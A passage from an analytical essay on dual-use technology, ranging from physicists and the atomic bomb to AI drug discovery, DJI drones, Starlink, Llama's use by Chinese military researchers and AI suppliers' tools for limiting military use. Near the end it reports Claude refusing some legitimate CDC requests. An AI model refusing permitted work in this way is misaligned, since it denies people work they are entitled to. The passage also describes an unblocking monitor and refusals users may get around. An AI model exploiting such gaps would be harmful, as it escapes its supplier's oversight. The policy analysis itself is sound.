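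A few physicists later refused to work on the bomb. Joseph Platt chose radar instead because he thought that making a huge bomb the first practical use of a great intellectual achievement was a perversion of it. Merle Tuve worked on a fuse for shells that he considered defensive. However, none of the refusals that Badash and colleagues collected dates from 1939, and most came in 1942 or later. The moral question seems to have become pressing for physicists when they were offered a job on the project. Some gave their accounts long after Hiroshima, which may have changed how they remembered their reasons.

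Most of the physicists therefore saw the military use but thought it remote. Telling them that fission might produce a bomb would have changed little, because they already knew.

### A drug company and 40,000 molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is the clearest example of a developer that had not recognised any harmful use for its technology. The small American company uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to explain how someone could misuse such software.

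In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces the opening of a 2022 paper he wrote with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues. They admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They had been vaguely aware of concerns about germs and toxic chemicals, but believed these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and nerve poisons had not made them think of weapons.

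The company had studied toxicity only to make drugs safer, so its staff had no occasion to consider other uses for that knowledge. When they explored the question for the conference, their model proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise felt no different from their ordinary work. The team decided not to narrow down the list or make any of the molecules.

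Critics objected that a predicted molecule is far from a weapon. In the blog post *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) pointed out that such predictions don't show whether anyone could make a substance at a reasonable cost, or whether it would behave as expected. Promising drugs often fail for these reasons. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements that have little to do with toxicity, and a government willing to break the law already has chemical agents that are deadly enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seemed possible in theory could fail in practice. Written knowledge was never enough to build an atomic bomb, either. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that quickly generating so many candidates could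 still speed up a weapons programme.

The objection is persuasive about the danger, and the number 40,000 sounds more alarming than it should. But the company had never examined the risk, so it had not concluded that the risk was small. Von Csefalvay says that almost anyone in the field knows that people could misuse these tools. If so, Ekins and Urbina probably knew this in general but had not applied it to their own company, which is how experts can miss a use that outsiders find obvious.

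### What life scientists report

Surveys of life scientists give a better idea of how common such oversights are than one company's admission does, though they cover harmful use in general, by terrorists as well as armies.

For *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed researchers at a leading American university in early 2022 and analysed answers from 127 people who work directly with DNA or RNA. They asked each participant about only one kind of risk, so few people answered any one question. They asked how often participants considered that risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical researcher in their field should consider it.

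| Risk | Had formal training on it | Considered it at least as often as they thought a typical colleague should | Felt an unofficial responsibility to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 70% | 7 of 25 | 71% |
| Deliberate misuse of materials | 13% | 2 of 31 | 82% |
| Release of dangerous information | 7% | 8 of 28 | 93% |

Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, the most common answer was that they had never or almost never considered deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information. Yet large majorities felt responsible for considering these risks. Those who overlooked the risks therefore did so mainly because the question had not come up, rather than because they thought misuse was somebody else's problem.

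They may not have overlooked much danger. When asked how much harm carelessness in their laboratory could do, 71 of 91 participants answered none or a small amount, and almost all of them worked with fairly low-risk organisms. But people who have never considered how someone might misuse their work are poorly placed to judge how much harm that misuse would do. The survey covered only one university, and about half of those invited did not respond. Greene and colleagues suspect that those who did not respond would have been even less interested in the subject.

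Awareness also varies by field. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, on a Swiss initiative, reports that researchers who worked with dangerous infectious agents routinely discussed misuse with colleagues. Participants thought awareness was low in most other fields, even among safety officers and managers. Low awareness does not seem to be limited to rich countries, since *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites similar findings from countries including Argentina, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine.

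Between October 2004 and May 2005, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert ran 25 university discussion seminars, 24 of them in the United Kingdom, after interviews had suggested that few British life scientists knew much about dual use. In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005), they describe asking participants whether scientists should have done or published certain experiments, including an Australian one that had unexpectedly produced a much deadlier mousepox virus.

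Many participants answered that the work was inevitable because if one laboratory didn't do it, another would, and soon every expert would know how. Dando and Rappert had prepared slides on increasingly worrying research to find the point at which people would object. The examples included an effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. They dropped some of these slides because participants who considered science inevitable thought the examples made no difference.

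In these seminars, people who had given dual use little thought accepted it within an hour. They made the same argument as Snow in 1939, but with less support. Snow was writing about a discovery that laboratories around the world were already pursuing, whereas according to Clancy's figures, most discoveries have no second discoverer for many years. Some participants also contradicted the argument by saying that publication was fairly safe because an article doesn't contain enough information to repeat the work.

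The largest survey of the subject suggests that life scientists are less fatalistic. In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Research Council invited 10,000 of them to take part, and 1,570 completed the survey, according to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) concluded that there might be considerable support for oversight run by scientists themselves, but that scientists needed clearer guidance on which research was of concern. With a response rate below 16%, the survey probably attracted people who already cared about the issue.

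### What Asilomar left out

Badash and colleagues' main example of scientists who extended their responsibility to basic research is the biologists of the 1970s. Paul Berg had already halted his own virus experiment when, in 1974, he led a group that called on scientists to pause some work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming the work.

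The organisers knew that the technique might have military uses, but they limited the meeting to accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the opening that the technique could be very powerful in biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question.

The Asilomar organisers had some reason to leave biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had been open for signature since 1972 and came into force a month after the meeting. Diplomats were already dealing with the problem, and a narrow agenda made it easier to reach agreement in a few days. But the treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union had signed it, and some Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, while their government was starting a large secret weapons programme that would use genetic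 engineering.

A discussion of weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme. Leaving weapons out may have had a more lasting effect on how biologists understood their responsibilities. The meeting led to safety rules to keep organisms from escaping, and safety later became part of biologists' normal training. In the 2022 survey, 70% of those asked about accidents had received training on them, while only 13% of those asked about deliberate misuse had. Asilomar can't fully explain this gap, since accidents are also far more common than misuse and employers are liable for them.

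### Computer vision and surveillance

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, helps doctors read scans and cars avoid pedestrians. It can also track a crowd or find a target. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Nature Asia's press release on their study (2025), the number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

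These figures are better evidence of how often research leads towards surveillance than of how often it leads to war. The field grew enormously over those decades, so the papers' share of research may not have risen even though their number increased fivefold. Extracting data about people is also a broad category, which includes detecting pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them.

The study found that papers often used language that could hide the connection with surveillance, such as calling people "objects". It is hard to tell from this language whether researchers overlooked the surveillance use or accepted it and preferred not to mention it. "Object" is an ordinary technical term in the field, so a researcher may use it for years without considering who will be watched.

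Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, other public sources and six databases of arms and surveillance companies, and found documented links to military or surveillance work for 44% of the sponsors, or about 206. About 30% of those sponsors did not publicly disclose the connection.

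A company that advertises to armies or police forces knows about the use and has accepted it. The link may be weak, though, because a large conglomerate can sell weapons through one division and sponsor a conference through another. But the real share may also be higher than 44%, since Garcia and Katirai could count only links they found public evidence for.

They wrote partly for researchers who may not know that others could use their work for surveillance or killing. If they are right about those researchers, the same technology can belong to two of the four cases at once, because the sponsor has accepted the military use while the researcher who developed the method has not thought of it.

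### Money, divided work and unfamiliar customers

Money can make developers more or less likely to notice a military use. A firm that wants defence contracts has a reason to look for one, as the Wright brothers did. A firm with only civilian customers may gain nothing from looking. If it finds a military use, it may need export licences, face awkward questions from its staff and attract its government's interest. University scientists have a similar disincentive. In the survey by Greene and colleagues, most participants thought career pressures discouraged researchers from considering these risks, and only seven thought the opposite.

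Recognising a harmful use can also bring in business. Ekins reports that after he and Urbina published their paper, companies and American government organisations contacted them about collaborations and business ideas. But this interest followed wide publicity, so a firm that quietly examined its own product could not expect the same.

Dividing up the work makes developers more likely to overlook military uses. A university team publishes a method, a company builds it into a product, and a contractor adapts the product for an army. The managers of the Manhattan Project kept most of their staff ignorant on purpose, but in civilian research the same ignorance arises without deliberate secrecy. It is especially likely with foundation models, general AI models that other firms adapt to particular tasks. Trusilo and Danks (2024) point out in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*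 that companies build these models so that others can apply them almost anywhere. Someone at each stage can truthfully say that their own part has no particular military purpose.

Civilians may also not know what soldiers need. People who ask whether their product could be a weapon tend to think of explosives and poisons, but armies also need communications, maps, repairs and intelligence. The hobbyists who wrote Betaflight were improving small drones for fun, and their software suited an army that needed large numbers of cheap drones.

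The same ignorance can lead developers to exaggerate a danger, as critics argued the drug company did with its 40,000 molecules. It can also lead them to misjudge what form a real weapon would take. In March 1939 Szilard thought that one type of uranium bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to travel by boat. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt contained a similar warning.

### Armed forces also miss military uses

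Military experts were also slow to recognise the atomic bomb, which suggests that ignorance of war is not the main reason civilian developers overlook military uses. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia told the Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, though he thought it unlikely. Enrico Fermi then explained the research to Navy and Army officers. According to Badash and colleagues, the Navy preferred an engine to a weapon because an engine that needed no oxygen would let submarines stay under water indefinitely. The Navy offered $1,500 for research.

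The Army was not much quicker. At the first meeting of Roosevelt's uranium committee that October, the participants argued over whether new weapons or troop morale won wars. Eugene Wigner gently suggested that if morale was what mattered, the Army could cut its spending on weapons. The Army's representative then agreed to provide some money.

In Britain Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed that nobody could make an atomic bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, persuaded Winston Churchill to tell the air minister the same. The British project had nearly ended when Frisch and Peierls, neither a military expert, produced their calculation. Germany reacted faster. By the summer of 1939 its army had an office for nuclear research, although the superiors of the physicist in charge were sceptical.

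Most of these officials had heard of the bomb and thought it remote, as Bohr did. The Navy's preference for an engine was also reasonable, since the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955 and changed naval warfare. Knowing that the bomb came first makes it easy to call these judgements oversights.

Fission was an unusually strange technology, so armed forces may be better at recognising the uses of more familiar ones. But to recognise its military use, someone had to combine a reliable estimate of what uranium could do with an idea of what a country at war would spend on it. Asking civilian developers to consult soldiers would therefore identify some military uses, but soldiers can't assess a technology whose limits nobody has measured.

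### Whether training and review help

Trusilo and Danks argue that developers share responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't foresee it or want it. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Since almost any AI system could be useful in a conflict, civilian AI developers bear some responsibility for that use unless they take steps to make it less likely.

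This means developers can't excuse themselves by saying they never asked. It also answers Rutherford's view that responsibility lies with the community, at least for uses that are easy to predict. But if nearly every AI system has a foreseeable military use, from translation programs to programs that select targets, developers need more than foreseeability to decide which uses to worry about.

Trusilo and Danks propose that developers put hidden marks in a model's weights, monitor and report its use in conflicts, and have people with different backgrounds test what it can do. Broad testing could reveal uses the developers had not noticed. Monitoring could show that a use they thought remote had begun, if they still control access to the model. The marks might help show whose model someone used but would not prevent the use.

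Training is the most common recommendation. It makes sense for people who have never considered misuse, but none of these surveys tested whether it changes what they do. In the 2022 survey, far more people had received training on accidents than on releasing dangerous information, yet about the same share in both groups, a little over a quarter, met the standard they set for others. This suggests that training is not enough, but the evidence is weak because the groups were tiny and people may set different standards for different risks. Dando and Rappert's seminars give another reason for doubt, since many participants who learned about dual use responded that nothing could be done.

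Journals have more experience with review. In 2003 a group of mostly American editors agreed to examine papers for security risks and reject those whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected the results.

| Who reviewed the work | How much they received | How much they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra security review |
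| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biological submissions | 28, none rejected for this reason |

The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged only two applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific grounds. These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare or that reviewers miss most of them. If one in 10,000 of the Nature group's submissions was seriously dangerous, there would have been about seven, and 28 flags would suggest a careful search. If one in 100 was, there would have been about 740, and the reviewers would have missed at least 96% of them. Nobody knows the true rate, and experts disagree about which research to count.

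Reviewers may be missing dual-use papers. In 2007 an American advisory board proposed a system in which the lead scientist first decides whether a project needs a closer look. If that scientist has never considered misuse, the project may never reach a reviewer. Many journals also had no system at all. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use".

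Review can still affect what people publish. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference checked Ekins and Urbina's paper before they submitted it. They had already left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins says publication took five months. A larger dispute began in late 2011 over two papers on changes that could let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The American advisory board recommended publishing them without certain details. The following February, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing them in full, once the organisers of the research had dealt with public concerns. By then the experiments were over, and the remaining argument was about how much to reveal.

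Dangerous information is easier to handle early in a project. Participants in the 2022 survey rated the burden of handling it on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.39 when designing a project to 3.29 when writing it up. Greene and colleagues therefore favour a short checklist for every project, such as one that the Netherlands Biosecurity Office has developed. Most researchers could finish it quickly, and a few would get expert help. A checklist might have led the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to consider misuse before a conference organiser asked them about it, but it would do little to restrain a company that already wants military customers.

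## How civilian products reach armed forces

A developer that wants to prevent a military use of its product has to know how an army would get it. An army can buy the product openly, get it through resellers in other countries, adapt a civilian version in the field, buy a contractor's system that contains it, or download it for free.

| Route | Where the maker can intervene | What the maker would have to know |
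|---|---|---|
| Open purchase | At the sale, and later if the product needs the maker's servers | Who the buyer is and what the buyer plans |
| Resale through other countries | In contracts with resellers, or when someone activates the product | Where the product ends up |
| Adaptation in the field | In the design, and when the owner wants repairs or updates | What the owner has changed |
| A contractor's system | In the contract or licence | What the whole system does and who uses it |
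| Free download | Before publication | What strangers will do with it years later |

A soldier who buys one cheap drone looks like any other customer. Resellers make the buyer even harder to identify, and an army needs only one reseller willing to sell. If 95% of resellers honour a maker's ban on military sales, a buyer who tries ten of them has a 40% chance of finding one that doesn't, and a buyer who tries fifty has a 92% chance.

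A contractor may not need the maker's consent. Trusilo and Danks describe how Palantir, an American defence software company, demonstrated an assistant that combined live battlefield data with a language model and suggested courses of action. The model came from EleutherAI, a research group that had published it for anyone to use, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that its developers had intended it for war. Claude also reached classified American networks through Palantir, but under a contract whose terms Anthropic could at least negotiate.

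Some makers plan the military sale from the start. Chapman (2022), who invests in defence companies, recalls in *Reliance on Dual-Use Technology Is a Trap* that young companies were repeatedly encouraged to build for the commercial market first and adapt the product for the Pentagon later. Chapman objects that this gives soldiers technology at best five to ten years old. That may be true of swarming software, but the war in Ukraine shows that soldiers can also use new consumer products straight from the shop.

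### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Governments that try to limit weapons by treaty face much the same problem as these makers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect whether such treaties are possible.

The first property, called distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. If the two uses look alike, a state can break a treaty by passing off military uses as civilian, so the treaty needs to allow closer inspection.

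The other property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more uses a technology has, the more an inspection reveals beyond what the inspectors came to check. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also see how the country makes its other military drones, along with the trade secrets of its civilian ones.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
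|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for a treaty: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Possible with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft | Worst prospects: drones since 2006, cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because a treaty there needs thorough inspections that no state can safely allow.

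Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on the 24 technologies that, by their definition, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed character over time, which made 29 cases in all. They rated the two properties for each case, then examined treaties, failed negotiations and government records. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judged that 23 of the 29 cases strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral.

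Long-range rockets are their most convincing example, because the same two rivals negotiated before and after the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Better spy satellites also helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the clearer picture to differences between missiles and space rockets.

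The overall score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the support for their own theory. They also gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings, judging that each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and that the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspections can work. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, so it counts as strong support for the theory, but it would have been a counterexample if chemical technology had been put in the dead zone. They justify the choice by the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but biological weapons have a narrow role too.

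### Why general-purpose AI is hard to separate

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, and any sign of its purpose will be hidden in its code. A state that let inspectors examine the code might reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. In an appendix, they give the same two ratings to computer chips and high-performance computers, which they left out of the test because these are not weapons in themselves.

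Alan Hickey of OpenAI looked for a stage of AI development at which civilian and military uses might be separated. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, Hickey explains that the data, algorithms and chips that go into a model are useful for almost anything. Once a company has trained the model, a state can adapt it cheaply with a much smaller set of specialised data. Separating the uses becomes harder as models improve, because a more capable model is usually a more general one. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports.

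Hickey thinks civilian and military uses are easiest to separate where a model is connected to military hardware. A missile has a limited range and costs a lot to repurpose, so other states can infer something about its purpose even if its software is general-purpose. This distinction would suit a treaty on weapons, but it doesn't cover planning, intelligence analysis or hacking, which need no special hardware.

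The argument applies less to a company than to a foreign inspector. Whether an AI system is military depends largely on who uses it and for what. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see users' accounts and requests, so it can sometimes recognise a military use that nobody could detect by examining the model.

### DJI drones in Ukraine

The Chinese company DJI has about 80% of the world market for consumer drones, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use DJI's Mavic, a small four-rotor camera drone that sold on Amazon for €600 or more in 2023.

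DJI (2022) said in April 2022 that it did not sell its products for military use, repair drones it had identified as military, or help anyone modify its products for war. It said its resellers had agreed not to supply customers who "clearly plan" a military use, and would lose DJI's business if they did. On 26 April the company suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine (Gordon, 2022). Taras Troiak, the chairman of a Ukrainian federation of drone owners, doubted that this would stop the Russian army. In the BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine*, he said that shops might run out within months but that people could easily smuggle drones in from China.

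In the first half of 2023, Ukraine received an estimated "millions" of Chinese-made drones and parts, mostly through European intermediaries. Chinese trading firms shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drone equipment to Russia in the same period. C4ISRNET's *Ukraine continues to snap up Chinese DJI drones for its defense* (2023) takes these figures from a New York Times analysis of customs data. That October, Ukraine's prime minister said his country was buying 60% of all the Mavic drones DJI made. DJI called the claim totally misleading and said he had no insight into its production.

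DJI's contracts had an obvious gap, because a volunteer or trading firm could avoid appearing to "clearly plan" military use by keeping quiet. In July 2023 a Russian volunteer group also got around DJI's technical limits by releasing "1001", replacement software for the Mavic 3 that removes restrictions on height, distance and no-fly zones and stops the drone from broadcasting its identity. The group installs it only at approved service centres, to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, reports that there were more than 400 centres by August 2024 and that the group claimed 250,000 converted drones by the end of May 2025. Nobody can verify that total, but it implies about 560 drones a day that spring, or one or two per centre, which is plausible.

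DJI's ban on military use did not help it in court either. In 2025 an American judge upheld the Pentagon's decision to list the company as a contributor to China's defence industry. According to DroneXL's *DJI loses Pentagon lawsuit* (2025), the judge found that DJI's technology had substantial military uses in theory and in practice. DJI pointed out that the court had found no misuse by the Chinese military, but also quoted the court's view that the ban was "irrelevant".

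Export restrictions that China imposed in September 2024 seem to have affected supply more than DJI's own rules. The restrictions applied to both Russia and Ukraine, but Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, complained in May 2025 that Russians could get Mavics while Ukrainians could not, according to UNITED24 Media's *China Reduces Mavic Drone Shipments to Ukraine, Expands Support for Russian Operations*. Ukraine's defence minister said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine could annually produce up to 10M drones* that the country had to look for them elsewhere. Both men had reason to blame China, but a government has the power to stop shipments at its border, which DJI lacked.

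Ukraine has since become much less dependent on finished Chinese drones. In 2026 its defence ministry reported that 95% of the drones it procured were Ukrainian-made. Many still contain Chinese parts, although Kyiv Post puts the Chinese share of components at about 38% in 2025, down from nearly all in 2022. A maker of small motors is even less able than DJI to know where its products end up.

### Starlink and Starshield

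SpaceX is in a much stronger position than DJI because its Starlink terminals are useless without its satellites. The company knows each terminal's location and account, as an engineer explained in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, but it doesn't know who is holding the terminal.

Ukraine's army began to rely on Starlink within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022. That September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of it to control drones. By then SpaceX had announced Starshield, a separate service for governments, and in September 2023 the US Space Force awarded the company its first Starshield contract, worth up to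 $70 million. SpaceX was willing to do military work, but it wanted armed forces to use a different product under different terms.

Ukrainian troops kept using Starlink to fly drones, and Russian troops obtained it too. SpaceX never officially sold the service in Russia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russians had imported terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. By the end of 2025, Russia was mounting the terminals on attack drones that could reach targets 80 kilometres behind the front. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, dates the turning point to 26 January 2026, when a drone guided by Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours.

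SpaceX and Ukraine responded with two limits. SpaceX enforced a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour on Starlink terminals in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). Since 2 February, it has also blocked every terminal in Ukraine that the country has not put on a whitelist of approved devices. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and service centres, and the army has its own channel. The whitelist lets SpaceX identify which side is using a terminal, which it could not do on its own.

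The Starlink restrictions seem to have had a large effect at first. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* relays Ukrainian claims that Russian assaults had stopped in places. Russia's defence ministry said the loss had made no difference to its drone units, but according to blue News this statement infuriated pro-Russian war bloggers, who had been reporting serious outages. The bloggers' anger is better evidence than either government's statement. However, the whitelist was not secure, and investigators later found that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Khimich concludes that a mass-market civilian service can't reliably keep out hostile users, so someone has to restrict civilian sales or accept the risk.

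Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine's Starshield connections began to drop out above 160 kilometres an hour, without warning, and missions failed. The restriction lasted more than a week. Musk then said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, replied that the country was physically unable to use Starlink for medium- and long-range attacks. But The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026) reports that fast medium-range attack drones using Starshield had helped Ukraine gain the upper hand in several areas that year. Both can be true if Beskrestnov meant only the civilian Starlink service.

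It is still unclear who ordered the limit on Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network. Reuters traced the order to the White House, while CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk. Musk and American officials each publicly said that only the other could have made the decision.

A speed limit can't separate attack from defence. The October limit hampered the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones, because interceptors have to be fast. According to Beskrestnov, some of Ukraine's own attack drones fly at only 70 to 90 kilometres an hour. Unlike DJI, SpaceX could change within hours what both armies were able to do. But it had to rely on crude signs such as speed and location, or on a list that someone else compiled.

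### Llama and the Chinese army

Meta released its open-weight Llama models under a licence that forbade military use. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. They had built it by further training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

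Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its licence, but it could not take the model back. Llama runs without a connection to Meta, so the company learned of the project only because the researchers published it. Secret projects could break the licence in the same way, so nobody can tell how common such uses are.

The case is better evidence that the licence failed than that Llama made the Chinese army stronger. The training set was tiny compared with the trillions of words used to train a leading model, and nobody outside the project confirmed how well the tool worked. Meta also said the Llama model was outdated by then.

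Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama for national security. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had mainly restrained organisations that comply with American contracts, including the American arms industry. The change narrowed the disadvantage this created for them but did not reduce China's access to Llama.

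Withholding Llama today would do little to keep good models from Chinese military researchers, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the leading closed models by only a few months. Every other army can use these models too.

### Why nuclear safeguards work better

Civilian and military nuclear production are also hard to separate. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. An American intelligence estimate from 1963 warned that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were barely distinguishable from a peaceful programme.

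The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and run reactors if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count and measure, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb.

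Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference from drones to the narrow role of nuclear technology. A reactor is separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector can see all of it and learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal their industry's nuclear secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

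Fissile material can't be in two places at once, so anyone who diverts it leaves a shortfall that inspectors can look for. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. This works less well at plants that dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium, because the material has to be measured instead of counted. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, a shortfall of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could be either a measurement error or a theft.

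Nuclear safeguards have also failed where a state hid a whole programme. Iraq passed inspections in the 1980s while working to enrich uranium at sites it had not declared, so the International Atomic Energy Agency was given wider powers in 1997. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The system succeeded partly because both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed other countries to join, whereas no pair of great powers has wanted to keep small drones out of other armies' hands.

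Inspectors can account for plutonium by checking whether any is missing, but they can't do this for AI models because copying a model leaves the original in place. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the hardware. Hickey suggests tracking the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and they have few buyers. Together with satellite images of power use and cooling at large data centres, this tracking might show that a country is training a powerful model. It would not show whether the model was for military or civilian use, which the country might not have decided yet.

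## What happens when a company limits military use

DJI often could not tell which of its customers were soldiers, but a company that sells directly to an army can try to set conditions. Several AI companies have done so since 2014, and most later relaxed or dropped them. In 2026 Anthropic kept two of its conditions, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain.

### The tools a supplier has

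A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a product. It is easy to write and can be very precise, but the supplier has to detect violations. This is hardest on a classified network, where an AI company may see nothing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could observe of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests. A built-in monitor scored them for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's ban on certain uses therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise.

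A supplier can also train a model to refuse some requests. Because the refusal is part of the model, it works even on a network the supplier can't see. However, the model has to judge a request by its wording, which may not reveal the purpose. An analyst who asks for every phone that was near a certain building might be tracing a foreign spy or the people at a protest. Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

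Control over updates gives a supplier a lot of power when the product depends on the supplier's equipment, as Starlink does, but much less when the product is a model running on the customer's own network. Once Claude is installed there, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before accepting. Anthropic can decide what goes into the replacement, but the Pentagon can keep using the old version.

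Declining to sell to a military requires no monitoring and leaves no doubt about what the supplier allows. But it also rules out harmless uses of the supplier's product along with harmful ones, and a rival may make the sale instead.

| Tool | Does it work on a network the supplier can't see? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Only if the customer obeys it | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
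| Trained refusal | Yes, unless users find a way round it | It blocks some legitimate work and misses disguised requests |
| Control of updates | Only for later versions | The customer can keep the old version |
| Declining to sell | Yes | A rival may sell instead |

### How earlier limits ended

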